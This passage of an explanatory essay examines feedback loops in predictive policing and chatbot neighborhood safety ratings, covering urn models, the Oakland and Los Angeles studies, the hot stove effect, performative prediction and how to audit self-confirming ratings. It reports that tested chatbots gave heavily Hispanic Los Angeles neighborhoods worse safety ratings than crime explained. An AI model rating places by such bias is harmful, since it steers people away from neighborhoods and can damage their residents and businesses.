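Now suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in A and an 11% chance in B. In proportion to those rates, B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them. If the urn is balanced, 500 days in A produce 50 new balls on average and 500 days in B produce 55. B therefore gets 52.4% of the new balls, which raises its share of the urn above 50%. When B's share reaches 80%, it gets 81.5% of the new balls, so its share keeps rising and A's shrinks toward zero.

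The runaway can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share takes roughly 180 years to climb from 50% to 60% on average. In a real town, luck in the early draws would matter far more. When crime rates are nearly equal, the practical problem is that the starting records persist. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more, when officers find several crimes a day, or when old records drop out so that each new crime carries more weight.

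### Oakland's drug records

Testing a model like this on a real city requires knowing the true amount of crime, which police records don't show. Drug use can be estimated without those records because people report it in health surveys. Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit, and William Isaac combined such a survey with census data to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records of drug crimes.

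In the estimates, drug use was spread across much of the city. But the software would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods, where the police had recorded most drug crimes, according to Lum's summary in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although their estimated drug use was similar. The police never acted on these forecasts. Oakland turned down predictive policing, according to the headline of Motherboard's *minority retort why oakland police turned down predictive policing*.

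Ensign and colleagues used the same data to fill their urn. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and the next had 379. Survey-based estimates of actual drug use were closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In a simulation of 1,000 days, it ended up with 100%.

They got the same result when they paired the busiest area with one chosen at random, which had only seven recorded incidents. The busiest area had 87 times as many, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high, so the randomly chosen area should have received 39% of the patrols.

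In these runs, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate how PredPol drops old crimes. This keeps the urn small, which should speed up the runaway feedback, though Ensign and colleagues report similar results without removing balls.

### What calls from residents change

Police discover most drug possession themselves, but they learn of most recorded crimes from victims or witnesses. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share that victims or witnesses report at around 80%, and the share that comes from police on the scene at about 6%. Residents of B can call the police even when the officer is in A, so their reports limit how far the urn can drift.

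Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the model, assuming that residents report crimes at a rate that matches the true one. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, an area gets full credit for its crime on days when the officer visits and half credit on other days. The long-run share of patrols that go to A, written x, then satisfies

x = a(1 + x) / [a(1 + x) + b(2 − x)]

where a and b are the crime rates of the two areas. The table applies this to the Oakland areas and the invented ones. Its last column repeats the calculation with discovered crimes carrying only 6% of the weight.

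| Areas compared | Correct share for the area with more crime | Only discovered crimes count | Discovered and reported count equally | Discovered crimes have 6% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's busiest and next busiest | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Oakland's busiest and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| Invented, with rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.5% |

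Residents' crime reports greatly reduce the error but don't eliminate it. When the mix of reported crimes and crimes police find themselves resembles an ordinary department's, the model's error almost vanishes. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offenses that police go looking for, such as drug possession. But the correction works only if residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes their results look better than they would be in practice.

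### Throwing records away

Ensign and colleagues also found a fix for the urn. After the officer discovers a crime, the town draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws have different colors. In effect, the town discards a share of each area's discovered crimes equal to the share of days the officer patrols there. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the town discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

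Suppose an officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either area. Over 100 days, 90 visits to A produce 45 crimes and 10 visits to B produce 5. Keeping a tenth of the crimes found in A and nine-tenths of those found in B leaves 4.5 in each, which matches the areas' equal crime rates. Reported crimes don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

Ensign and colleagues tested a fix that filters the crimes going into PredPol's algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the split between Oakland's areas varied wildly from run to run. With it, the split stayed around the correct share, though the forecasts remained noisy.

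The filter discards 41 of the 50 crimes in the example. Inverse-probability weighting keeps them all and weights each one by one divided by the chance of observing it. Each crime observed in A counts as 1/0.9 and each one in B as 1/0.1, or ten, so the estimate for each area is 50. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to reach some people than others, and Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a version of it.

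Weighting corrects the average but adds no information. B's figure of 50 rests on five crimes. If the officer had found three, which is quite likely in ten visits, the figure would have been 30. At one visit in a hundred, every crime would count a hundred times, so a single unlucky day would make a quiet area look terrible, and with no visits there would be no data to weight.

### What happened with real patrols

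PredPol's defenders objected that the Oakland simulation used the wrong kind of data, since the company says it makes no predictions about drug crime and doesn't use arrests. Lum and Isaac replied, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that they chose drugs because they could compare the police records with outside evidence. Their data included incidents that led to no arrest. They argued that any police data are uneven, whether because of officers or callers, and that software will at best reproduce that unevenness.

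Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, tested for bias using actual patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map with 20 target boxes, drawn either by the kind of algorithm PredPol uses or by a human crime analyst, and they didn't know which. Both kinds of map were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

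The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days. Across whole divisions, arrests were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

The result is reassuring about a narrow question. The Markup (2021) describes the study as research by PredPol's founders and notes that it compares the software with police analysts. If the analysts' maps were already biased, this comparison wouldn't reveal the same bias in the software. Brantingham and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or offenses where officers have more discretion. The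 trial also wasn't designed to reveal a feedback loop. Police used one kind of map or the other on randomly assigned days, so crimes recorded while using either kind presumably went into the records behind both.

Victims' reports have their own bias. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines it in Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. The researchers used the answers to simulate the crimes in each district and the smaller number that victims would report. Forecasts based on the reported crimes moved predicted hot spots away from dangerous districts where few victims report, toward districts with high or medium crime where many do.

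If two districts each have 100 robberies a month, but victims report 60 in one and 20 in the other, police following a forecast based on those reports will send three times as many patrols to the first. Excluding crimes that police discover themselves doesn't help, because victims reported every robbery in the data. The error also persists without a feedback loop. A neighborhood whose residents are willing to call the police could get a worse safety rating than an equally dangerous one whose residents have given up calling.

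It is hard to guess which neighborhoods report fewer of their crimes. Akpinar and colleagues review American research that found no consistent link between a neighborhood's poverty and its residents' reporting. In one study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method for flagging areas whose records look unusual compared with those of similar areas, but it doesn't estimate how many crimes are missing.

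### Patrols that prevent crime

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. An officer on a street may prevent a burglary, and a burglary that doesn't happen adds no ball to the urn. The loop could then correct itself, because a patrolled area would produce fewer records and drop down the list.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added home and business burglaries to the crimes behind its forecasts, which changed where the boxes fell. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare places that received patrols with similar places that would have received them under the old settings.

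The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no evidence that the crime moved to neighboring areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, although that finding is weaker. The feedback loop therefore dampens itself when a system learns from burglaries but reinforces itself when it learns from traffic stops. Racial gaps still widened, as arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to increase.

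Replacing software with human judgment doesn't remove the loop either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with hot spots policing, in which police map recent crimes and patrol the clusters. Crimes entered the simulated records if a nearby officer detected them or, in some runs, if a resident reported them.

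Both approaches developed a bias. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and usually the fairest between Black and white neighborhoods, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run could reverse that ranking. In some settings the patrols drifted toward white neighborhoods, unlike in Oakland, so the direction of the error apparently depends on a city's records as well as the method. The simulation's weakness is that it treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and lets patrols detect crime but never prevent it.

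By 2026, the argument had moved from whether these systems work to which kinds do. R Street Institute's July review, *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), reports mixed results for place-based forecasting. It describes the most transparent forms as promising, provided police check that the tools work and add safeguards. Police data analysis has also spread beyond maps. According to a September 2026 report by 404 Media, relayed on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, describes departments using AI to draft reports and analyze evidence. If software helps write the records that other software is trained on, it will become harder to separate what happened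 from how somebody described it.

### Warnings reduce the evidence

Advice to avoid a place reduces the number of people observing it, unlike a bad rating from patrol software, which sends more. On the invented street near the station, a police forecast of crime would bring more officers, who would record more offenses. The chatbot's warning instead keeps away passers-by who might have reported a crime, reviewed the café or mentioned that nothing happened.

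The errors need different remedies because a heavily patrolled area has too many records, while an avoided area has too few. A town can discard some of the extra records or reduce their weight. In an avoided area, if one traveler in 100 ignores the warning, inverse-probability weighting would count that person's experience 100 times, so one bad evening could give the street a bad rating again. If nobody ignores the warning, there is no way to calculate what travelers would have found there.

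Fewer records don't always worsen a rating. A system that counts robberies could rate an avoided street as safer even as each walk there becomes riskier, and that misleading rating might bring visitors back. A rating based on reviews would stay the same without new visitors, because there would be no new reviews.

Both kinds of loop can operate on the same neighborhood. A reputation for danger may bring extra patrols, which record more trespassing, and keep diners away, which leaves restaurants with fewer reviews. The ratings from the chatbots that Nguyen and Lin tested tracked homicides more than trespassing, which limits the effect of extra patrols on those ratings. Fewer reviews could still matter, since models tend to name restaurants that many people have written about.

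### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and economists use the term "hot stove effect" for errors that last because people stop looking. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. The cat is right to avoid hot lids, but because it avoids all of them, it never learns that cold ones are safe.

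Suppose two streets both deserve a 7 out of 10. Five early visitors to the first have bad luck and give it an average of 4, while five early visitors to the second all give it a 10. Travelers skip anything rated under 5, so nobody returns to the first street and its rating stays at 4. The second attracts 45 more visitors, whose scores average 7, and its rating falls to 7.3. Both early ratings were off by three points, but only the overestimate got corrected. The two streets now average about 5.7, so travelers as a group underrate them.

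Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even if people still sometimes choose the worse-rated option, but less often. If five more people try the first street and score it 7 on average, its rating rises only to 5.5, while the other street has had 45 visitors whose scores could correct its rating. The gap would close eventually, but slowly, because the low rating means fewer people visit and score the first street.

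This can happen without prejudice or a faulty algorithm. Suppose 1,000 streets all deserve a 7, and individual scores typically differ from that by 2.5 points. With five early scores each, about 37 streets would average below 5 by chance. With 20 early scores each, practically none would. Places that few people have described are therefore the most likely to get stuck with a low rating. A neighborhood that starts with a bad reputation can get stuck even without bad luck.

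For places, the effect should be strongest when the rating comes from visitors' opinions. Residents still walk down an avoided street and call the police when something happens, so crime data keeps coming in. But they rarely review their own street, so what they know is left out of the rating unless somebody asks them.

### Old text without an expiry date

A chatbot's rating can also go stale because old descriptions of a place accumulate. PredPol's method discounts old crimes, since the boost from each one fades and the suggested training window is 365 days. A language model learns from text that can be decades old, and an article from 2012 doesn't lose influence with age unless the developer reduces its weight.

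Suppose local news sites ran 40 stories a year about shootings on one street from 2010 to 2014. The shootings then stopped, and for the next ten years the same sites ran four stories a year about things like a school fair or a new bakery. A model trained on all of this coverage would have 200 stories about shootings and 40 about everything else, so 83% of the stories would be about shootings that had stopped years earlier. A forecast with PredPol's one-year window would use no data from the years of the shootings.

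People write several articles within days of a shooting, but they seldom write about a year without one. A neighborhood therefore gains a bad reputation much faster than it can lose one, even if the reporting is fair and no one is warned away. Avoidance would slow the recovery further, because some of the visitors who stay away would have written something newer.

Retraining on more recent text doesn't necessarily solve this, because developers usually add the new text to the old instead of replacing it. Later writing may also repeat earlier stories, as when a travel blog copies an older list of dangerous areas and publishes the same information under a new date. If the blogger used a chatbot to write the list, the next model could be trained on the old model's warning as if it were independent evidence.

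Some warnings may still be up to date. A model may learn from phrases such as "used to be" that a place has changed, and Nguyen and Lin found that most models' ratings broadly matched recorded crime. But their comparison doesn't show how old the text behind a rating was. A model whose ratings match the city's general pattern could still be wrong about a particular neighborhood, especially one that has changed quickly.

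Web search gives a chatbot access to newer material, including this year's crime figures, but it can also return an old article or a rating site with undated data. If the warning includes a link, the user can at least open it and check the year.

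## When the loop fades, settles or locks in

Put together, the links can produce a warning that dies out within a few updates or one that fixes a street's reputation for decades. One equation shows the difference:

next rating = base level + gain × current rating

Here the rating measures danger from 1 (very safe) to 10 (very dangerous), the reverse of the scale Nguyen and Lin gave their models. The base level is the part of the next rating that doesn't depend on the current one, such as the effect of poor lighting. The gain is how much the next rating changes when the current one changes by one point.

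### An error that fades

With a base level of 3.5 and a gain of 0.3, a rating of 5 reproduces itself, because 3.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5. If a chatbot wrongly starts at 7, the next three ratings are 5.6, 5.18 and 5.05. Each round keeps 30% of the error, so an error of 2 points shrinks to about 0.05 after three rounds. Some people avoid the street needlessly before the rating recovers. An error alone therefore doesn't cause lock-in, the state in which a wrong or outdated rating no longer corrects itself.

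With a gain of 0.9, the same error would take 35 rounds to shrink that far. With a gain above 1, it would grow each round until the rating reached the top of the scale. The gain can also be negative, for instance if a warning prompts the city to improve the lighting. At −0.5, a rating that is 2 points too high becomes 1 point too low, then half a point too high, and so on until the error disappears.

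A mistake that the system repeats in every round doesn't fade. GPT-4o-mini's penalty for a heavily Hispanic neighborhood in Los Angeles was 1.14 points. If the model added that penalty to every new rating and the gain were 0.3, the rating would settle 1.63 points too high. The model's bias would account for 1.14 of those points, and extra danger caused by the warnings would account for the other 0.49.

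Computer scientists study such loops as performative prediction, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use for predictions that change what they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually cope by retraining the model on the newest data, releasing it and later repeating the process. A model is at a stable point, as with the rating of 5, if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model back.

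Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the model's influence is weak enough. They multiply the amount the data shift when the model changes by a ratio that depends on how the developer scores errors, and the product must be below 1. For squared error, the most common way of scoring, the ratio is 1, so for a single rating the condition is a gain between −1 and 1. The proof also requires a score that changes smoothly and penalizes large errors increasingly heavily. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

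A developer can sometimes calculate the gain from three consecutive ratings, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows. In the example, the rating first fell by 1.4 points, from 7 to 5.6, and then by 0.42. Dividing the second change by the first gives a gain of 0.3. But this works only if nothing else changes on the street. If new streetlights had lowered the base level by half a point before the third rating, that rating would have been 4.68 and the calculated gain 0.66.

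Real neighborhoods also change for reasons unrelated to the rating. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) therefore replace the fixed stable point with a moving one and study when retraining can keep up with it. In the simple equation, retraining always lags a little. If the base level fell by 0.2 points every round, the rating would stay about 0.3 points above the street's actual danger for as long as the improvement continued.

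The gain can also differ between streets, which may change their order of risk. Suppose a quiet side street has a base level of 3.5 and a gain of 0.3, and a busy street has a base level of 4 and a gain of 0.1. The side street settles at 5 and the busy one at 4.4. The side street is then more dangerous, but only because of its rating. This pattern is plausible because extra people reduced risk more in Chicago's quieter areas than in its busiest ones.

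### How large the gain might be for AI advice

Nobody has measured the gain for AI advice, but the evidence on single links allows a rough estimate. It starts from a rating that is one point too high and multiplies four numbers:

- AI guides 10% of visits to the street. This is the share that Chen and colleagues assumed for restaurants, not a measurement.
- The extra point turns away 30% of those visits. This is a guess, and probably a high one. A warning in an Airbnb review cut a listing's occupancy by between 1.5% and 3.7%, though those guests had other reviews to read.
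- Risk per visit rises by 0.25% for each 1% fall in visits, as the Chicago data on visitors imply for robbery and street theft.
- The next rating rises by 0.57 points if risk doubles. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by about 1.14 points between the safest and most dangerous neighborhoods in Los Angeles when only crime varied. The estimate assumes that the street lies halfway between them, that the safest has almost no crime, and that a retrained model would respond to a change over time as it does to a difference between places.

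The product is about 0.004, so a one-point error would come back as about 0.004 points. The table shows how this changes with the share of visits guided by AI and under two less cautious assumptions. The first uses the Chicago station closures, where risk rose 1.1% for each 1% fall in the number of people. The second adds a rating that rises in proportion to danger, so a street rated 5 would go to 10 if its risk doubled.

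| Share of visits that AI guides | Visitor estimate | Station closure estimate | Station closure estimate with a proportional rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.65 |

The gain exceeds 1 only under the least cautious assumptions, and then only if AI guides more than about 60% of visits. The last column shows that a more accurate system can have a stronger loop, because a rating that closely tracks danger also tracks the danger it has caused.

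The gain could even be negative. If the next rating follows the number of robberies instead of the risk per visit, 3% fewer visits would mean about 2% fewer robberies, and the rating would improve slightly. *Human Mobility in Large Cities as a Proxy for Crime* also suggests a negative gain, because busier areas had more property crime even per person. But its simple comparison of city areas is weaker evidence than the Chicago studies.

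Copied text may feed an error back faster than changes on the street do. Suppose one in five of the texts that a model learns from about a neighborhood repeats an earlier chatbot's rating. A fifth of any error then returns in the next rating, even if nobody avoided the place. That is a gain of 0.2, about fifty times the street's contribution in the first estimate. The one-in-five figure is invented, and no study has measured the real share. This loop changes only the rating, not the street, unless people act on it.

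All these figures assume that every guided visitor hears the same error. If visitors were spread evenly over five chatbots and only one of them rated the street a point too high, the effect on the street would be a fifth as large. But the chatbots may well make similar errors. For each pair of their five models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 to 0.52 in which restaurants the two left out. If errors in safety ratings were correlated at 0.4, the average error of five models would typically be 72% as large as one model's error, compared with 45% if the errors were independent. Averaging would help even less with the penalty on Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles, because all seven models tested had it.

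### Two ratings that are both accurate

With a gain this small, a one-time error disappears almost at once. Lock-in needs something the equation leaves out. The likely candidates are people who respond to a cut-off, damage that outlasts the warning, and missing data.

In the equation, each extra point of danger keeps a few more people away. Software often uses a cut-off instead, as in Microsoft's patent for walking routes, or an app that hides every area below a certain safety score. Suppose a street's danger is 4 if people come and 7 if they stay away, and that people stay away from anything rated above 6. If the street starts with a rating of 5.9, people come, the danger is 4, and the next rating is 4. If it starts at 6.1, people stay away, the danger is 7, and the next rating is 7. Either rating is then accurate and stays the same, so the starting rating determines whether the street ends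 up at 4 or 7.

An analyst who compared the rating of 7 with the current danger on the street would find nothing wrong. The rating was wrong at the start, when the danger was 4, but it never gets corrected because the danger has risen to match it.

Small improvements don't bring people back to such a street. If better lighting lowered the danger by 0.8 points whether or not people came, the avoided street would go from 7 to 6.2, still above the cut-off. If it lowered the danger by 1.2 points, the rating would fall to 5.8, people would return, and the danger would drop to 2.8. If the city then removed the lights, the danger would rise only to 4. A temporary effort can therefore have a permanent effect if it is large enough to bring people back. Likewise, one bad winter that pushed a street from 4 to 6.5 could leave it at 7 for good.

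The changes in this example are much larger than the evidence from Chicago supports. If the rating is proportional to risk, going from 4 to 7 means a 75% rise in the risk to each visitor. To cause that rise, about 40% of people would have to stay away based on the station closures, or nearly 90% based on the visitor data.

If AI guided only 10% of visits and all of those people obeyed, the risk to everyone else would rise by between 3% and 12%. A cut-off of 6 could then trap only streets whose danger was already above about 5.8 on the visitor estimate or 5.4 on the station estimate. If AI guided half of all visits, those thresholds would fall to 5.0 and 2.8. Both Chicago estimates come from much smaller changes, so the figures for half of all visits are the least certain. The AI share therefore matters more when people respond to a cut-off, because it affects how many streets could have two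 outcomes as well as how fast an error fades.

### Damage that outlasts the warning

Suppose the original loop, with its base level of 3.5 and gain of 0.3, starts with a mistaken rating of 7. The café closes during the first round, and the dark, empty unit raises the base level to 4.2. The next ratings are 6.3, 6.09 and 6.03, and the rating settles at 6 instead of 5. The original error has faded as before, but the street is a point more dangerous than it would have been, and the new rating is correct.

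This kind of lock-in can happen even if the rating has no cut-off, because the owner's decision to close acts as one. A café can run at a small loss for a while and then shut, and it doesn't reopen just because the rating later improves. How long the damage lasts depends on how easily someone else can take over the unit. Crime around the temporarily closed Los Angeles restaurants fell back as soon as they reopened, while the gap in house values along the borders of the 1930s redlining maps took decades to narrow.

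The effect of a warning therefore depends on its timing as well as its size. A 3% fall in visits may make no difference to a café with healthy profits, but it could close one that is already behind on its rent. The gain estimate misses this because it multiplies average effects, which spreads the loss evenly over all streets. A few streets could suffer lasting damage while the average gain stays close to zero.

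### Places that drop out of the data

If nobody visits or writes about a place, a system that learns only from visitors has no new data to correct its rating. The next rating is then the same as the current one, as if the base level were 0 and the gain 1. An error of 2 points stays at 2 points however often the developer retrains, which is the most extreme form of the hot stove effect.

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulated how such a loop could develop in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The researchers took the recorded movements of 4,000 to 8,000 people in each area and let software choose where each of them ate. The simulated people kept their real schedules and traveled realistic distances, and each venue could take only a limited number of customers. Every simulated week for about three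 years, the researchers retrained the software on the previous four months of visits, including visits it had recommended. A venue with no visits in that period disappeared from the recommendations.

By the last six months, 21% to 71% of the venues got no visits from the simulated people, depending on the city and which of four recommendation methods the software used. When the researchers trained the software only once, at the start, the range was 5% to 30%. Retraining caused more than half of the loss in every city and with every method. Each update removed more places from the data used for the next one, although developers normally retrain to keep a system up to date.

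The loss was heaviest in neighborhoods that already had few visits. In a neighborhood one standard deviation busier than average for its city, the odds that a venue went unvisited were 48% lower. Venues in lower-income areas also went unvisited more often, although this link was much weaker.

The simulation is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because in the main version everyone followed the software on every restaurant trip. When the researchers let people ignore some of its suggestions in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited. "Unvisited" also refers only to the simulated people, so a real restaurant in that position would still have had other customers. The software recommended restaurants, not safe streets, but the mechanism doesn't depend on judging danger. A system that only predicts where people will go can stop recommending places in a neighborhood.

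Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that moved less popular venues up the list. It cut the number of unvisited venues in Boston by 54% to 75%, but made the software up to 15% less accurate at predicting where people had gone. Most of the reduction came from keeping a few visits going to each place, which kept it in the data.

Old texts stay in a language model's training data, so a neighborhood doesn't drop out of it in this way, but they also slow the correction of an error. Hardt calculated by how much. Suppose a system starts with 100 outdated texts about a neighborhood, and each round adds 10 accurate new ones and 10 that repeat the system's current rating. The error would halve every round if the developer trained only on that round's additions, but it takes 16 rounds to halve if the developer keeps everything. In Hardt's model, the error still disappears eventually if enough fresh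 text keeps arriving, but it never shrinks without fresh text.

### Why a stable rating need not be the best one

On the street with two outcomes, 4 and 7 are both stable points with no error. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either, although everyone who lives or works on the street would be better off at 4.

Even when there is only one stable point, it may not be the most accurate choice. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A system that developers judge only on its errors could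 likewise score better by exaggerating danger if avoided streets turned out to be more predictable than busy ones, which no study has tested. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and the most accurate predictions lie close together when the model's influence is weak, so at the gains in the table's first column the difference would be tiny.

Checking that ratings match the facts on average doesn't solve the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 paper, proves that a predictor can pass very strict checks of this kind and still have the largest possible error once people have reacted to it. Suppose a rating of 4 always leads to a danger of 4, while a rating of 5.5 leads to a danger of 1 or 10 with equal probability. Both ratings are right on average, but the second is off by 4.5 points every time.

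Stability still has practical advantages. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a stable point is easier to certify than the best possible result, and that the main methods for reaching one need only retraining. But a stable point can be extremely hard to find when the model's influence is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the number that Perdomo and colleagues required to be below 1 reaches roughly 1, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient method.

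If people respond to a cut-off, there may be no stable point. In a market where pickpockets work the crowd, the danger might be 7 when people come and 4 when they stay away. If people again avoid anything rated above 6, a rating of 7 empties the market and the danger falls to 4. The next rating brings the crowd back, and the danger returns to 7. Retraining would keep switching the rating between 7 and 4 forever.

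Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that switching between models at random solves this, however people respond. For the market, the system could publish a rating just below 6 in two rounds out of three, chosen at random, and just above 6 in the rest. The danger would then average 6, and no single rating would have fitted those rounds better. The result also holds when several companies make predictions at once, and when the data depend on every earlier version of a model, as they would on a street where an old warning had closed the café.

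The drawback is that a developer has to release and observe many versions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, presents a method that needs far fewer. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes about 50% more releases with the new method, but took at least ten times as many with the earlier one. The number of releases also grows with the number of adjustable values in the model, so the method would suit a simple scoring formula but not a language model with billions of such values. Each release would also have to stay in use long enough for visitors and shopkeepers to react, which could take months.

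Random switching wouldn't necessarily free the street that is stuck at 7. That rating is already stable, so it meets the researchers' standard without any switching. The street would recover only if some of the random ratings fell below 6 and enough people came back to see it.

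## How to audit a rating that changes what it measures

The usual way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happened. A self-confirming rating can pass this check because the advice helped produce the outcome.

### How accuracy can rise while people come to harm

Medical forecasts have the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, and then treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the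 patients it would help most.

Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors. With treatment, 40% of them survive six months, compared with 60% of the other patients. Without treatment, 25% of them do, so under the new policy 15 more of every 100 such patients die within six months. Researchers often judge a model like this by its AUC, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

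A hospital that looks only at accuracy might also make the opposite mistake and stop using a model that helps. When a model directs treatment to the right patients, some of those it predicted would die may survive, which lowers its accuracy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a change in accuracy can still reveal harm if the auditor knows what people did before the predictions were introduced. To apply this to streets, suppose nobody warned visitors off any street until a rating came out, and the rating separates dangerous streets from safe ones better after its release than it would have before. Only the warned streets had a reason to change, so they must have become more dangerous. But real neighborhoods had reputations long before chatbots, and people who avoid one street walk down another, so in practice better accuracy only hints at harm.

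A better sign comes from calibration, meaning that outcomes match forecasts on average. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its release, either nobody acted differently because of it or acting differently made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model still forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 25% survive, and an auditor could spot that gap. Retraining the model on the new patients would close the gap and hide the evidence, as on the invented street where a rating of 7 was accurate only because people stayed away. An auditor should therefore save a rating system's first set of ratings and keep checking them after the company replaces them.

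That still leaves the auditor unsure what caused a gap. A fuller audit checks each link of the loop in turn.

### Step one: compare the rating with facts it hardly affects

The auditor needs a measure of danger that neither the advice nor police patrols can easily change. Homicide is a good candidate because nearly every killing is discovered, and because the number of killings in Chicago hardly changed with the number of people present. The auditor can then compare neighborhoods with similar homicide rates but different ratings. If the lower ratings go mainly to neighborhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents, the rating reflects something besides danger.

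Fame could explain a neighborhood's low rating, since a model may have read more bad news about a well-known place. Nguyen and Lin checked this by controlling for each neighborhood's Wikipedia page views and how often its name appears in a large public collection of training text. Neither control reduced the penalty for Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles.

Homicide is rare, which limits its use. A neighborhood that averages four killings a year will have two or fewer, or six or more, in nearly half of all years by chance alone. Combining five years of data reduces this problem, but the figure may be out of date. Many killers also know their victims, so the homicide rate is only a rough guide to a stranger's risk.

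Victim surveys include robberies that nobody reported, but few are large enough to describe a single neighborhood. If a survey reaches 200 residents and 2% of them have been robbed, the estimate is based on four people. A survey of residents also leaves out visitors who were robbed there.

An auditor can also send observers to every street at the same hours, without telling them its rating, to note things that advice changes slowly, such as lighting, traffic speed and boarded-up buildings. They can count passers-by and open shops too, but those counts belong in the third step, because advice can change them within weeks. Archived street photographs are a poor substitute for these visits, since Tan found that a new image can change a street's score when the street itself hasn't changed.

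This comparison can show that a rating is wrong today, but even a rating that passes may have made the street worse, for example by driving people away years ago.

### Step two: measure who follows the advice

This step requires a record of what the system told people and what they did next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that somebody has to save the predictions when they are made. If the company doesn't record which neighborhoods its chatbot warned about in March, nobody can later separate the effect of the warning from the effect of whatever prompted it.

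The best comparison is between users who ask about the same area. The company shows the warning to a random half of them, then compares how many in each half go there.

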